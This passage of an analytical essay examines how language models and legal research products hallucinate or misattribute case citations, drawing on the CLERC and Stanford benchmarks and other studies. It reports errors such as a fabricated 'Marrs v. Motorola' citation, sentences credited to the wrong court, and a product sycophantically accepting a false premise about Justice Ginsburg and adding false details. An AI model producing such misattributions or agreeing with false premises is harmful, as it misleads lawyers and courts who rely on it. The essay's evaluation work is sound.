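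But it assigned both cases to the wrong courts. It also presented a passage about producing "a representative of the estate ad litem" (someone to stand in for the dead man's estate in the lawsuit) as a quotation from 379 F.2d 94. The passage closely follows the judge's own earlier paragraphs, which were in the prompt. The model had taken reasoning from the opinion it was continuing and credited it to a decision made years earlier. A lawyer who did this in a brief would be presenting a new argument as settled precedent.

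In the second example, the model fabricated a citation with supplied cases in its prompt. It was drafting an opinion on a disability claim by a Motorola employee named Marrs. The draft ends with a list of references that includes "*Marrs v. Motorola*, 908 F.2d 1385 (7th Cir. 1990)", but the decision at 908 F.2d 1385 is *Short v. Belleville Shoe Mfg. Co.* The model had combined the party names from the case it was drafting with the reporter reference of another case. CLERC's scoring would count this as a hit because 908 F.2d 1385 was on the list of expected citations.

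Supplying the cases did not prevent this fabrication and may have provided half of the material for it. One example doesn't show how common the error is, but it does show that the hits in CLERC's table can include fabricated citations. The table's false positives can also include real citations.

### Sorting harmless differences from errors

Hou and colleagues wrote *Gaps or Hallucinations?* partly to address this weakness. They call any difference between the model's paragraph and the judge's a gap, then ask which gaps make the model's paragraph unacceptable. Their classification has ten types in three groups.

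| Group | Types | Counts as hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic gap | Repetition; wrong citation format; wrong structure, such as ending the case early; wrong style | Yes |
| Target mismatch | Discussing one by one the cases that the judge cited in a string, or the reverse; missing how one case treats another; combining or separating rules from several cases differently | No |
| Citation content mismatch | A claim that does not fit the cited case; an error due to a badly chosen passage; a citation that is nonexistent, unexpected or missing | Yes |

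A reader can spot an intrinsic gap from the prompt and the paragraph alone. To find gaps in the other two groups, the reader has to compare the paragraph with the judge's version or the cited sources. The main improvement on CLERC's scores is the middle row, which does not penalise a model for organising its citations differently from the judge.

Some of the boundaries between acceptable errors and hallucinations are hard to defend. In a military case about forfeited pay, the judge explained that one decision, 47 M.J. 370, had essentially reversed another, 45 M.J. 567. The model wrote that the first court found a violation of the Constitution and that, "Similarly", the second found none. Hou and colleagues classify this as a target mismatch, which they would accept on its own. They count the paragraph as hallucinated only because it also left out a third case. A court would probably object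 much less to the missing case than to a lawyer's reliance on a reversed decision.

The last row also counts omissions as hallucinations. Llama-3 missed over a third of the expected citations in CLERC, so omissions alone could account for many of its paragraphs counted as hallucinated.

### The 80% hallucination rate

Hou and colleagues then built an automatic detector to apply these groups at scale. With help from a co-author who is a tenured law professor, they labelled 40 paragraphs written by GPT-4o and Llama-3. Twenty served as worked examples in the detector's prompt, and the other 20 were the test set. The detector is a language model that reads the instructions and examples, then assigns a new paragraph to one or more of the three groups or labels it "no gaps".

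They report that their best detector reached 80% precision and 67% F1. Precision is the share of predicted labels that match the human ones, averaged over the paragraphs. Both figures are imprecise because the test set had only 20 paragraphs, so one paragraph can move an average by up to five percentage points. If the 80% were a simple proportion of 20, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. No test paragraph had the label "no gaps", so the results don't show whether the detector can recognise one.

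Moreover, the detector with the highest precision was not the one that produced the main result. GPT-4o had the best precision, and Hou and colleagues considered it the most accurate at identifying hallucinations. Because of the cost, they instead ran Mistral-Nemo, a smaller open model, on 500 paragraphs by each of the two drafting models. Their summary measure is

GapHalu = (paragraphs with an intrinsic gap or a citation content mismatch) / (all paragraphs)

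| Share of paragraphs with | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic gap | 24.80% | 25.20% |
| Target mismatch | 82.99% | 84.96% |
| Citation content mismatch | 61.48% | 60.94% |
| Any hallucination (GapHalu) | 79.51% | 82.05% |

This is the basis for the claim that around 80% of the paragraphs contain hallucinations, even though the models had passages from the right cases. These hallucinations need not be fabricated citations, or even false statements about a case. A quarter of the paragraphs had an intrinsic gap, which could be a repeated sentence or a citation in the wrong format. The remaining hallucinations are citation content mismatches, which include omissions. GPT-4o does slightly better than Llama-3 on this measure, but worse on CLERC's false positive rate.

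The 80% figure could be too high or too low, because Hou and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the detector's errors. They found that Mistral-Nemo tends to over-predict gaps in every group, which would make 80% too high. Later in the same paper, they estimate that the true rate is above 80% because the detector tends to miss intrinsic gaps.

The human labels are a rough check on the detector's rate. The published percentages for the 20 example paragraphs correspond to four labels of intrinsic gap and nine of citation content mismatch, so at most 13 paragraphs (65%) contained a hallucination. That is lower than the detector's rate, but the sample is too small to rule out 80%.

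The human labels may be too lenient. The Puerto Rico paragraph received only the label "target mismatch", so it counts as acceptable. But the model wrote that bankruptcy does not alter a creditor's right to claim interest at the legal rate, and described this as "in alignment with 117 B.R. 15". The supplied passage from that case is about a mortgage lender's right to collect rents and does not discuss interest on a debt. This looks like misattribution, and neither the expert label nor CLERC's citation scores reflect it.

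Even the true rate would not show whether supplying the cases helped, because Hou and colleagues ran the detector only on paragraphs written from prompts that included passages.

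## GPT-4o and Haines v. Kerner: a chained citation examined

In *CLERC*'s appendix, Hou and colleagues illustrate hallucinated citations with one GPT-4o draft and excerpts from the passages in its prompt. The draft's citation to *Haines v. Kerner* is accurate, although it is their clearest example of a hallucination. At least one citation they count as correct credits a sentence to the wrong court.

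### The draft and its sources

Cleaves sued a city *pro se* (without a lawyer), and the city asked the court to dismiss his complaint. In the missing paragraph, the judge explained how generously courts read *pro se* complaints and cited four cases. GPT-4o received a passage from each: *Hughes v. Rowe* and *Estelle v. Gamble* from the Supreme Court, and *Matzker v. Herr* and *Bartholet v. Reishauer* from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It cited all of them except *Bartholet* and added *Haines*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision that the *Hughes* passage cites.

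| Point made in the draft | Authority cited | Likely source of the wording | CLERC's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court should not dismiss a *pro se* complaint if any set of facts could entitle the plaintiff to relief | *Haines*, 404 U.S. 519, 520-21 | *Hughes* and *Estelle*, which both credit *Haines* | False positive |
| District courts must give *pro se* claims fair and meaningful consideration | *Hughes*, 449 U.S. 5, 9-10 | The *Matzker* passage | Hit |
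| Courts must decide whether the plaintiff may present evidence | 748 F.2d 1142 (*Matzker*) | Unclear, but close to *Haines* | Hit |
| Courts apply liberal standards to these complaints | *Estelle*, 429 U.S. 97, 106 | The *Estelle* passage | Hit |
| A complaint must give the defendant notice of the claims | Rule 8(a) of the federal civil procedure rules | Probably memory | Unclear |

The choice of passage may explain why *Bartholet* is missing. The judge cited it for the rule that a complaint need not name the correct legal theory or statute, but the printed part of the passage is about whether a federal law on employee benefits applied to an unfunded plan. The prompt required GPT-4o to use every supplied case, but leaving *Bartholet* out was arguably better than forcing it into a paragraph about *pro se* complaints.

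The draft also ends by denying the city's motion, while the judge's paragraph only sets out the legal standard, a difference that none of the citation scores reflect.

### Which two citations counted as false

Hou and colleagues give the draft a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/4 and a false positive rate of 2/5. The recall is 3/4 because GPT-4o cited three of the four expected cases. The other two scores imply that Hou and colleagues counted five citations, three of them expected and two false.

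*Haines* must be one of the false citations. The other is probably part of the reference to *Hughes*. Lawyers often give parallel citations for Supreme Court decisions, which cite the same decision in different reporters. After "449 U.S. 5, 9-10", the draft adds "101 S.Ct. 173, 175, 66 L.Ed.2d 163", which cites *Hughes* in two other reporters. The *Matzker* passage contains this string, which fits Hou and colleagues' explanation that the false citations came from inside the supplied cases. The total comes to five only if the two parallel references count as one citation.

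Rule 8(a) is the other candidate, but it isn't a case and doesn't appear in the printed passages.

The draft contains no fabricated citation. *Haines* and Rule 8(a) are real, and the parallel references correctly identify a supplied case. Counting each case once would give four citations, with *Haines* as the only false positive, for a precision of 3/4 and a false positive rate of 1/4.

If parallel citations counted as false, the judge's own paragraph would have a false positive rate of one third, unless the same citations also appear earlier in the opinion. The paragraph gives parallel citations for both *Hughes* and *Estelle*, so it would score four hits and two false positives, leaving aside a short repeat reference to *Hughes*. If CLERC's automatic scoring treats parallel citations this way, part of GPT-4o's 6.41% average false positive rate consists of correct references to supplied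 cases.

### Whether citing *Haines* was a mistake

In *Hughes*, the U.S. Supreme Court called it settled law that courts hold a prisoner's own complaint, "however inartfully pleaded", to a less strict standard than one drafted by a lawyer. It cited its own decision in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972) for this. The quoted phrase is on page 520 of *Haines*, and the "no set of facts" test runs from page 520 to page 521, so the draft's pincite of 520-21 is right.

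The draft makes only one small error in describing *Haines*. It attributes to *Haines* the statement that courts must "liberally" construe *pro se* complaints. That word comes from *Estelle*, though the substance is much the same.

GPT-4o handled the famous phrase better than the judge's paragraph, which has "however unlawfully pleaded" and credits the words to *Hughes* without mentioning *Haines*. The wrong word, "unlawfully", could be the judge's mistake or a scanning error, since the dataset comes from scanned volumes. A drafting system given this opinion as a source could accurately copy a misquotation of the Supreme Court.

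GPT-4o also broke no instruction by citing *Haines*, because the prompt required it to use the supplied cases but did not forbid others. The prompt in *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models' answers to questions about scientific literature, does forbid citing papers outside the supplied list.

The real objection is that the draft cites *Haines* directly, although the prompt contained only other courts' accounts of it. The *Indigo Book*'s parenthetical form would have been accurate:

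*Hughes*, 449 U.S. at 9 (quoting *Haines*, 404 U.S. at 520)

Opening *Haines* would also have shown that it quotes the "no set of facts" test from *Conley v. Gibson*, a 1957 decision that the draft never mentions. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2007, in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*. A lawyer who copied GPT-4o's sentence into a brief today would be citing a real case, with the right pincite, for a test that federal courts no longer apply.

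### A sentence credited to the wrong court

The more serious error is in the draft's next sentence, which attributes to *Hughes* the requirement that district courts give *pro se* claims "fair and meaningful consideration". That phrase is not in the main text of the Supreme Court's opinion in *Hughes*. It appears in the *Matzker* passage, and the judge correctly cited *Matzker* for it.

The layout of the *Matzker* passage suggests how the mix-up happened. The passage has three parts in this order:

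- a sentence about less stringent standards for *pro se* complaints
- the citation to *Hughes*, including the parallel references
- a sentence about the district court's role, ending with "fair and meaningful consideration"

In legal writing, a citation normally supports the sentence before it. Liu and colleagues tell their citation checkers that the holding usually comes immediately before the citation. By this convention, *Hughes* supports the point about less stringent standards, but GPT-4o seems to have attached it to the sentence after the citation.

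The mistake gives the statement too much authority, because it attributes a Seventh Circuit sentence to the Supreme Court. An opponent who opened *Hughes* and didn't find the phrase would have good reason to distrust the rest of the brief.

After using *Matzker*'s sentence for *Hughes*, the draft cites *Matzker* for a different claim, that courts must determine whether a plaintiff "should be allowed to present evidence on his claims" before deciding a motion to dismiss. The printed part of the *Matzker* passage contains nothing like this. In *Haines*, however, the Court describes the issue as whether the district court was wrong to dismiss the complaint without letting the prisoner "present evidence on his claims". The omitted part of the *Matzker* passage may contain similar words, so a second misattribution isn't certain. The draft still states the law confusingly, because a court deciding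 such a motion generally takes the complaint's allegations as true and does not weigh evidence.

CLERC counts both *Hughes* and *Matzker* as hits. The draft therefore scores higher for citing *Hughes*, to which it attributes a sentence written by another court, and is marked down for *Haines* even though that citation is accurate.

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting legal hallucinations, describes errors that models make even when they have the authoritative text, such as attributing a legal standard to the wrong authority. This error can be hard to notice when both cases deal with the same subject, as *Hughes* and *Matzker* do. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), frontier models accepted 40–63% of citations to authorities that discussed the right topic but made a different point.

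### Copying or memory

The pincite is a clue to whether GPT-4o copied *Haines* from the supplied passages or remembered it from training. The draft has "520-21", but the printed part of the *Hughes* passage gives only page 520, which might suggest that the rest of the pincite came from memory.

The clue is weak. The printed excerpt from *Hughes* stops just before a sentence that cites *Haines* at 520-521. The *Estelle* excerpt ends with the sentence about liberal construction, and in the next sentence the U.S. Supreme Court discusses *Haines* and cites the same pages. The citation appears about 140 words into the *Hughes* passage and 125 words into the *Estelle* passage. CLERC splits cases into passages of about 350 words, so GPT-4o probably saw the page range twice.

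But the model could also have produced the citation without being shown it. Courts cite *Haines* very often, and often together with the other Supreme Court cases in the draft. A citator entry, Syfert's *Schilb v. Kuebel, 405 U.S. 948 (1972)*, quotes a 2022 opinion in *Curie v. United States* that cites *Haines* at 520–21, *Hughes* at 9–10 and *Estelle* at 106, the same pincites as the draft. A model trained on many such opinions could reproduce the three references as a group.

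CLERC's false positive rate excludes citations that appear earlier in the opinion, so GPT-4o presumably did not get *Haines* from the judge's preceding paragraphs.

Other details point in different directions:

- The string "101 S.Ct. 173, 175" includes page 175, which is in *Matzker*'s citation to *Hughes* but not in the judge's. This suggests copying.
- The draft cites *Hughes* at "9-10", while *Matzker* gives only page 9. This may have come from memory.
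- GPT-4o cited *Haines* but neither *Maclin v. Paulson* nor *French v. Heyne*, two less famous cases cited right after it in the *Hughes* passage. This fits memory, but it also fits a model choosing the case that the passage credits with the quotation.

The *Hughes* citation in particular looks like a mixture of the two. The output does not show which parts GPT-4o would have written without the passages.

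### Why copying a citation is easy

Language models like GPT-4o can copy strings from the prompt, even ones they did not see in training. They do this through attention, a mechanism that lets the model use earlier text when predicting the next token. Some attention components, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token or sequence and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a prompt contains "404 U.S. 519, 520" and the model has just written "404 U.S.", induction heads raise the probability of "519".

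This is useful for citations, because page numbers are arbitrary and a model can't work them out from the rest of the sentence. But the mechanism works on any repeated string, so it does not by itself distinguish the label on a supplied case from a citation inside that case.

The CLERC prompt may have made the inner citations especially useful to GPT-4o, because the prompt's passage labels contain no case names. To name a case it had been told to use, GPT-4o had to rely on its memory or on a citation inside another case. In the printed text, the name "*Hughes v. Rowe*" appears only in *Matzker*'s citation. Taking the name from there would have led GPT-4o to the sentence that it wrongly credited to *Hughes*.

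The prompt gave GPT-4o a more complete citation for *Haines*, a case it was not given or told to use, than for *Matzker*, which it was given. The *Hughes* passage cites *Haines* with its full name, reporter reference, pincite and year. The label for *Matzker* gives only "748 F.2d 1142", and the draft cites the case the same way, without a name.

This explanation fits the draft, but it remains a hypothesis. Hou and colleagues did not examine GPT-4o's internal activity, and they did not vary the labels or the inner citations.

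### A test with intact, masked and altered citations

An experiment could separate copying from memory by changing the inner citations and leaving everything else in the prompt alone. It would need three versions of each prompt:

- **Intact:** the passages keep their inner citations.
- **Masked:** a neutral marker such as "[citation]" replaces each inner citation to a case that is not supplied.
- **Altered:** each of those inner citations has a changed detail, such as a first page on which no decision begins.

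If GPT-4o still cited *Haines* with the masked prompt, it would be relying on memory. If it reproduced an altered page number, it almost certainly copied it from the prompt, since its training data would not contain the citation with that number. The changes would have to cover every mention in the prompt, because if *Haines* were masked only in the *Hughes* passage, GPT-4o could still copy the full citation from the *Estelle* passage.

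To calculate a chained-citation rate, let *D* be the set of distinct cases a draft cites. Let *I* be the cases cited inside the supplied passages, *S* the supplied cases, and *E* the cases cited earlier in the document. A possible chained citation is a case that is in both *D* and *I* but in neither *S* nor *E*. Adding up over all drafts,

chained-citation rate = Σ |(*D* ∩ *I*) \ (*S* ∪ *E*)| / Σ |*D*|

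In the Cleaves draft, *D* contains *Haines*, *Hughes*, *Matzker* and *Estelle*. Only *Haines* meets the conditions, so the rate is 1/4. Using distinct cases avoids counting parallel citations twice.

It would also help to know how many of the available inner citations the model uses:

uptake rate = Σ |(*D* ∩ *I*) \ (*S* ∪ *E*)| / Σ |*I* \ (*S* ∪ *E*)|

The printed passages cite three cases that were not supplied: *Haines*, *Maclin* and *French*. GPT-4o cited only *Haines*, so the uptake rate is 1/3. Including the omitted text would lower this rate, because it cites more such cases, including *Conley* in *Estelle*. The uptake rate would matter in an experiment with whole opinions. Longer documents contain more inner citations, so the chained-citation rate could rise even if the model became less likely to use any particular one.

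Both rates still include cases that the model would have remembered anyway. The masked prompt provides the correction. Using the same list of inner citations for both versions,

copying effect = rate with intact prompts − rate with masked prompts

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o cited *Haines* in 70 of 100 drafts with the intact prompt and in 40 of 100 with the masked one. The inner citation would account for 30 percentage points, and the model would probably have cited *Haines* without it in more than half of those 70 drafts. This calculation needs many drafts per prompt, but CLERC has only one. CLERC used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so running the same prompt again would add little.

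Both tests could underestimate copying. A marker like "[citation]" shows that a reference belongs there, which may prompt the model to recall one. Removing the marker in some runs would test for this. When the citations are altered, a model that has memorized the *Haines* citation may restore the correct page, so the share of drafts that reproduce the alteration is best read as a lower bound on copying. Using obscure cases like *Maclin* would reduce this problem.

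The altered prompts would also show whether the model repeats false references in supplied documents. A small alteration could test the explanation for the *Hughes* error. If the experimenters changed "173, 175" to "173, 178" in the *Matzker* passage and the draft then cited *Hughes* at 178, the model must have copied the citation from *Matzker*. The chained-citation rate would miss this kind of copying because *Hughes* is itself a supplied case.

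None of these rates shows whether a chained citation supports the draft's sentence, as *Haines* mostly does.

### How often models chain citations

Hou and colleagues call inner citations "a possible source" of hallucination but give only this one example. It is not typical, since they chose it to show hallucination and its false positive rate of 40% is about six times GPT-4o's average with supplied passages. Its precision of 60% is above GPT-4o's average of 52.84%, although they call it low.

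GPT-4o's average false positive rate of 6.41% is an upper limit on its rate of chained citations to cases outside the earlier text. If a typical draft had five citations, that would mean at most about one such citation in every three drafts.

Checking whether citations are correct does not show whether GPT-4o copied *Haines* or remembered it. Liu and colleagues instruct their checkers to determine whether a case exists, whether its name matches, and whether its quotations and holding are accurate. *Haines* should pass those checks either way.

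Research on scientific citations has a similar limitation. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations to real sources in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. One automated judge found that 15.9% of the sources did not support the claim, and another found 10.6%. Some models may have taken a reference from another paper's bibliography and attached it to the wrong claim, much as GPT-4o did with *Hughes*, or may have misread a paper they had found themselves. The percentages do not separate these causes.

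Repeated fabrications are a more direct hint of copying. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents software for checking scientific manuscripts, reports that an earlier project, GhostCite, found the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers. *sciwrite-lint* also warns that such references can spread when one AI-assisted paper cites another. But the 16 appearances don't prove copying, because models with similar training could invent the same plausible title more than once. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the later papers cite the earlier ones, or whether their authors had given the earlier papers to a model.

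## Legal research products that retrieve real cases

In the CLERC experiment, Hou and colleagues gave the models passages from the right cases. Commercial legal research products use RAG, so they have to find the cases themselves. Vendors have promoted RAG as a remedy for hallucinations. Invented cases seem to be uncommon in the products' answers, though none of the tests below counts them separately. Misattribution is common, and many of the examples resemble GPT-4o's mistake with *Hughes*, in which it credited one court with a sentence that another court wrote.

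### The Stanford test

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three legal research products and GPT-4 on 202 legal questions. GPT-4 answered without retrieving any documents. Two of the products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, search large collections of cases and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only practice articles written by in-house lawyers at Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw. The researchers publicly registered the questions in March 2024, before testing, so they couldn't choose questions based on which ones the products got wrong. They finished testing in May 2024, and the vendors have changed their products since.

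The set has 80 general research questions, 70 about law that varies by place or has changed over time, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise. One false-premise question asks for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

Reviewers with legal training scored every answer by hand for correctness (whether its statements are true and relevant) and groundedness (whether its sources support those statements). The two scores combine into three outcomes, shown here with example answers to whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage.

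| Outcome | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct, with sources that support it | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* |
| Incomplete | A refusal, or a correct answer without sources | Yes, citing nothing |
| Hallucinated | A false statement, or a correct one with a source that does not support it | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* |

Another reviewer scored 48 of the answers again without seeing the first scores and reached the same outcome for 85.4% of them.

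An answer can repeat a retrieved document faithfully and still count as hallucinated, for instance if the document comes from the wrong jurisdiction. But a product that read only *Hughes* and accurately copied its citation to *Haines* would be scored as fully correct, so the results don't show how often the products copied citations from the cases they retrieved.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
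|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

The last column shows hallucinated answers as a share of all answers that were either accurate or hallucinated. With 202 questions, chance alone could move most of the rates in the first three columns by five to seven percentage points.

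GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three products hallucinated less often, but Westlaw and Ask Practical Law did so partly by leaving more questions without a complete answer. Magesh and colleagues found that when these two did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't isolate the effect of supplying text. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, while the products ran on their vendors' own undisclosed instructions. A model told not to hedge will probably decline to answer less often, which gives it more chances to be wrong.

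Answer length explains part of the gap between the products. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one false statement. At the same error rate per word, 350-word answers would have raised Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

None of these rates separates invented cases from misattribution. The paper prints 20 examples of hallucinations by the three products, and none cites a nonexistent case. The closest is an invented paragraph in a real set of court rules. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate types of error, so one can't calculate a rate from them, but the examples suggest that the products' errors mostly involved real authorities. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open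 and understand the source to notice them.

### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts".

Whether these statements were false depends partly on what "hallucination" means. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive apparently used the word only for invented authorities, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. The LexisNexis promise is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that it would also be true of a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

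The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a working link to *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure decision by a different judge, probably because the search matched "Luther" and "judge".

After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its product and restated its promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests found a lower hallucination rate than the study did and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks, according to a Law.com report quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). Another commentary quoted there says both companies disputed the study's method but did not publish their internal data.

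The vendors' point about the questions is reasonable, because Magesh and colleagues made them difficult on purpose and say that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers see hallucinations in ordinary use. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask their products. However, Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the researchers had released their first results.

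### Four causes of error

Each product shows which documents it retrieved, but not which passages the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared the documents with the answers and assigned likely causes to each hallucination. An error can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
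| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the search missed the most relevant sources. For example, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude" when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The two terms sound similar but are unrelated.

An inapplicable authority is one that doesn't govern the question, perhaps because it comes from the wrong court or a later case has overruled it. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in the tax court. The passage given to the model may have left out what the case was about, or the model may have ignored that information.

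Reasoning errors occur when the model misreads material it has. In response to a question about the online game Second Life, Westlaw answered that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in their creations. But according to the passage it cited, it was the defendant, the company behind the game, that had announced it would recognise those rights.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In a trial run before the main study, Ask Practical Law AI accepted a false premise about Justice Ginsburg's position in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, which she had joined, and added more false details. Sycophancy was the rarest cause of error in the main study, although the LLRX review of the research cites that study and lists sycophancy among the most dangerous patterns. The products were most accurate on the false-premise questions, though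 the scoring there was lenient, since a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant sources.

Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, or about a fifth of all its answers, even though its search results often seemed relevant and helpful. For Lexis+ AI, hallucinations involving reasoning errors made up about 5% of answers. Finding the right case therefore prevents only some hallucinations, and the share it prevents depends on the product.

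### Losing track of who is speaking

A court opinion reports what the parties argued, what the lower court decided and what earlier cases held, often at length, before the judges reach their own conclusion. A model that treats all of this as the court's ruling will produce false statements with real citations. Seven of the 20 printed examples contain this kind of error, five from Westlaw and two from Lexis+ AI.

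| What the answer stated as law | Opinion cited or named | Where the statement came from |
|---|---|---|
| A federal sentencing statute is unconstitutional | *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* | The defendant's argument, which the court rejected |
| Players own what they create in Second Life | *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The defendant's announcement |
| A misdiagnosed patient without physical injury cannot recover for emotional harm | *Chizmar v. Mackie* | The trial court, which the Alaska Supreme Court reversed |
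| A ban on running a grocery store in a building may be unenforceable | *Doo v. Packwood* | The trial court, which the appeal court reversed |
| Using the interest on clients' pooled trust accounts for charity is automatically a "taking" of property | *Washington Legal Foundation* | A three-judge panel, which a larger panel of the same court overruled |
| Police may search a car for identification that the driver fails to produce | *People v. Lopez* | An earlier case, *Arturo D.*, which *Lopez* overruled |
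| Unauthorised camping on state land in Missouri is a crime | *Byrd v. State* | A statute that the court struck down |

In each case a database lookup would find the opinion, and a reader who skimmed it might well find the statement too.

The *Winter Rose Old Rock* error probably began with a case cited in the opinion, *United States v. Haymond*, in which the Supreme Court found one specific application of the same statute unconstitutional. Magesh and colleagues think Westlaw's answer turned this into a ruling by the Tenth Circuit, which decided *Winter Rose Old Rock*, that the whole section was unconstitutional. This is the reverse of the *Hughes* mistake, since Westlaw apparently attributed the cited case's holding to the opinion that discussed it, and made the holding much broader.

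In the *Lopez* example, Lexis+ AI named *Arturo D.* and described its rule as good law, but cited *Lopez*. If the model received only *Lopez*, it took *Arturo D.* from the text of that opinion. But the Lexis database presumably contains both decisions, and the product hides the passages it gave the model, so nobody outside the company can tell which of the decisions the model read.

The clearest example of a model relying on one court's description of another court's decision comes from the trial run, so the study's error rates do not include it. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Instead of *Casey*, it cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey*. No court has overturned *Reynolds*, and Shepard's, the Lexis citator, gave it a positive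 symbol.

An openly chained citation would have been safer here, because a lawyer who saw *Casey* in the answer could have run it through a citator and learned that it was no longer good law. The answer instead cited *Reynolds*, which would pass the same check, so the lawyer could not see that the underlying source had been overruled.

Retrieved text may have contributed even to the one invented provision among the examples. Westlaw's answer described a nonexistent paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a missed deadline takes away the court's power to hear the matter. Magesh and colleagues traced the idea to a 1996 bankruptcy court opinion that the product had retrieved. The model seems to have presented one court's view of the rules as their text.

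Errors like these have at least two possible explanations. The passage that reached the model may have stopped before the court rejected the argument, or the model may have had the whole discussion and misread it. The Second Life answer suggests a misreading, because the passage it cites makes clear who was speaking. Most of the other examples fit either explanation. Longer passages would help if the discussion was cut off, but not necessarily if the model misread it.

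Hiding a bad citation can still leave bad law in the answer. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the product adds citations after it has written the text and suppresses any case that has a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. One answer gave an exception to a rule about courts of equity without a citation or any warning about its source. The wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point.

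### A trial with law students

A randomised trial gives more favourable evidence for retrieval. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval. The trial involved 127 students at two US law schools. Each student completed six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned the tasks to these conditions (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The tasks included writing a legal memo, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint.

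The 2025 working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI, while o1-preview led to some additional ones. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made students more productive in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130% according to the published version.

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from the company that owns Vincent AI, goes further and says that the tool produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans. The working paper's own summary, "roughly the same amount", is the safer description. Neither vLex nor OpenAI funded the trial, though both gave the students free access.

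The trial measured students' finished work rather than the tools' raw answers. Students could correct or discard what Vincent AI gave them, so a low count of false material may partly reflect their checking. Vincent AI and o1-preview also differ in ways other than retrieval, such as the underlying model and the interface. The result is therefore good evidence that people can use a retrieval tool without submitting more false material, but weaker evidence that retrieval was the reason.

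### An independent test from July 2025

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the web. Law firms supplied 200 research questions, of which 199 were used because one contained an error. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which system had written them.

The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal products averaged six points higher for the quality of their sources. On the overall score, which combines accuracy, sources and presentation, the four AI systems scored 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI.

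Vals AI's evaluators gave partial credit, so an average accuracy score of 80% could come from many slightly flawed answers or from a smaller number of useless ones. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion in LLRX's review that roughly one in five answers contained errors. Vals AI reports no separate rate for invented cases, so its scores can't be compared with the Stanford percentages.

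ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answered from what it had learned in training. Although it disclosed that it was doing this, the fallback shows that a product with a search tool can still answer without retrieved text, which risks fabrication.

The largest vendors are missing from the results. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* quotes a report saying that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to enter Vincent AI but withdrew it before publication. Vals AI lets every vendor withdraw before publication. The published scores may therefore be better than those of the market as a whole, since a vendor that expects a poor result has a reason to withdraw.

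### Court filings drafted with retrieval tools

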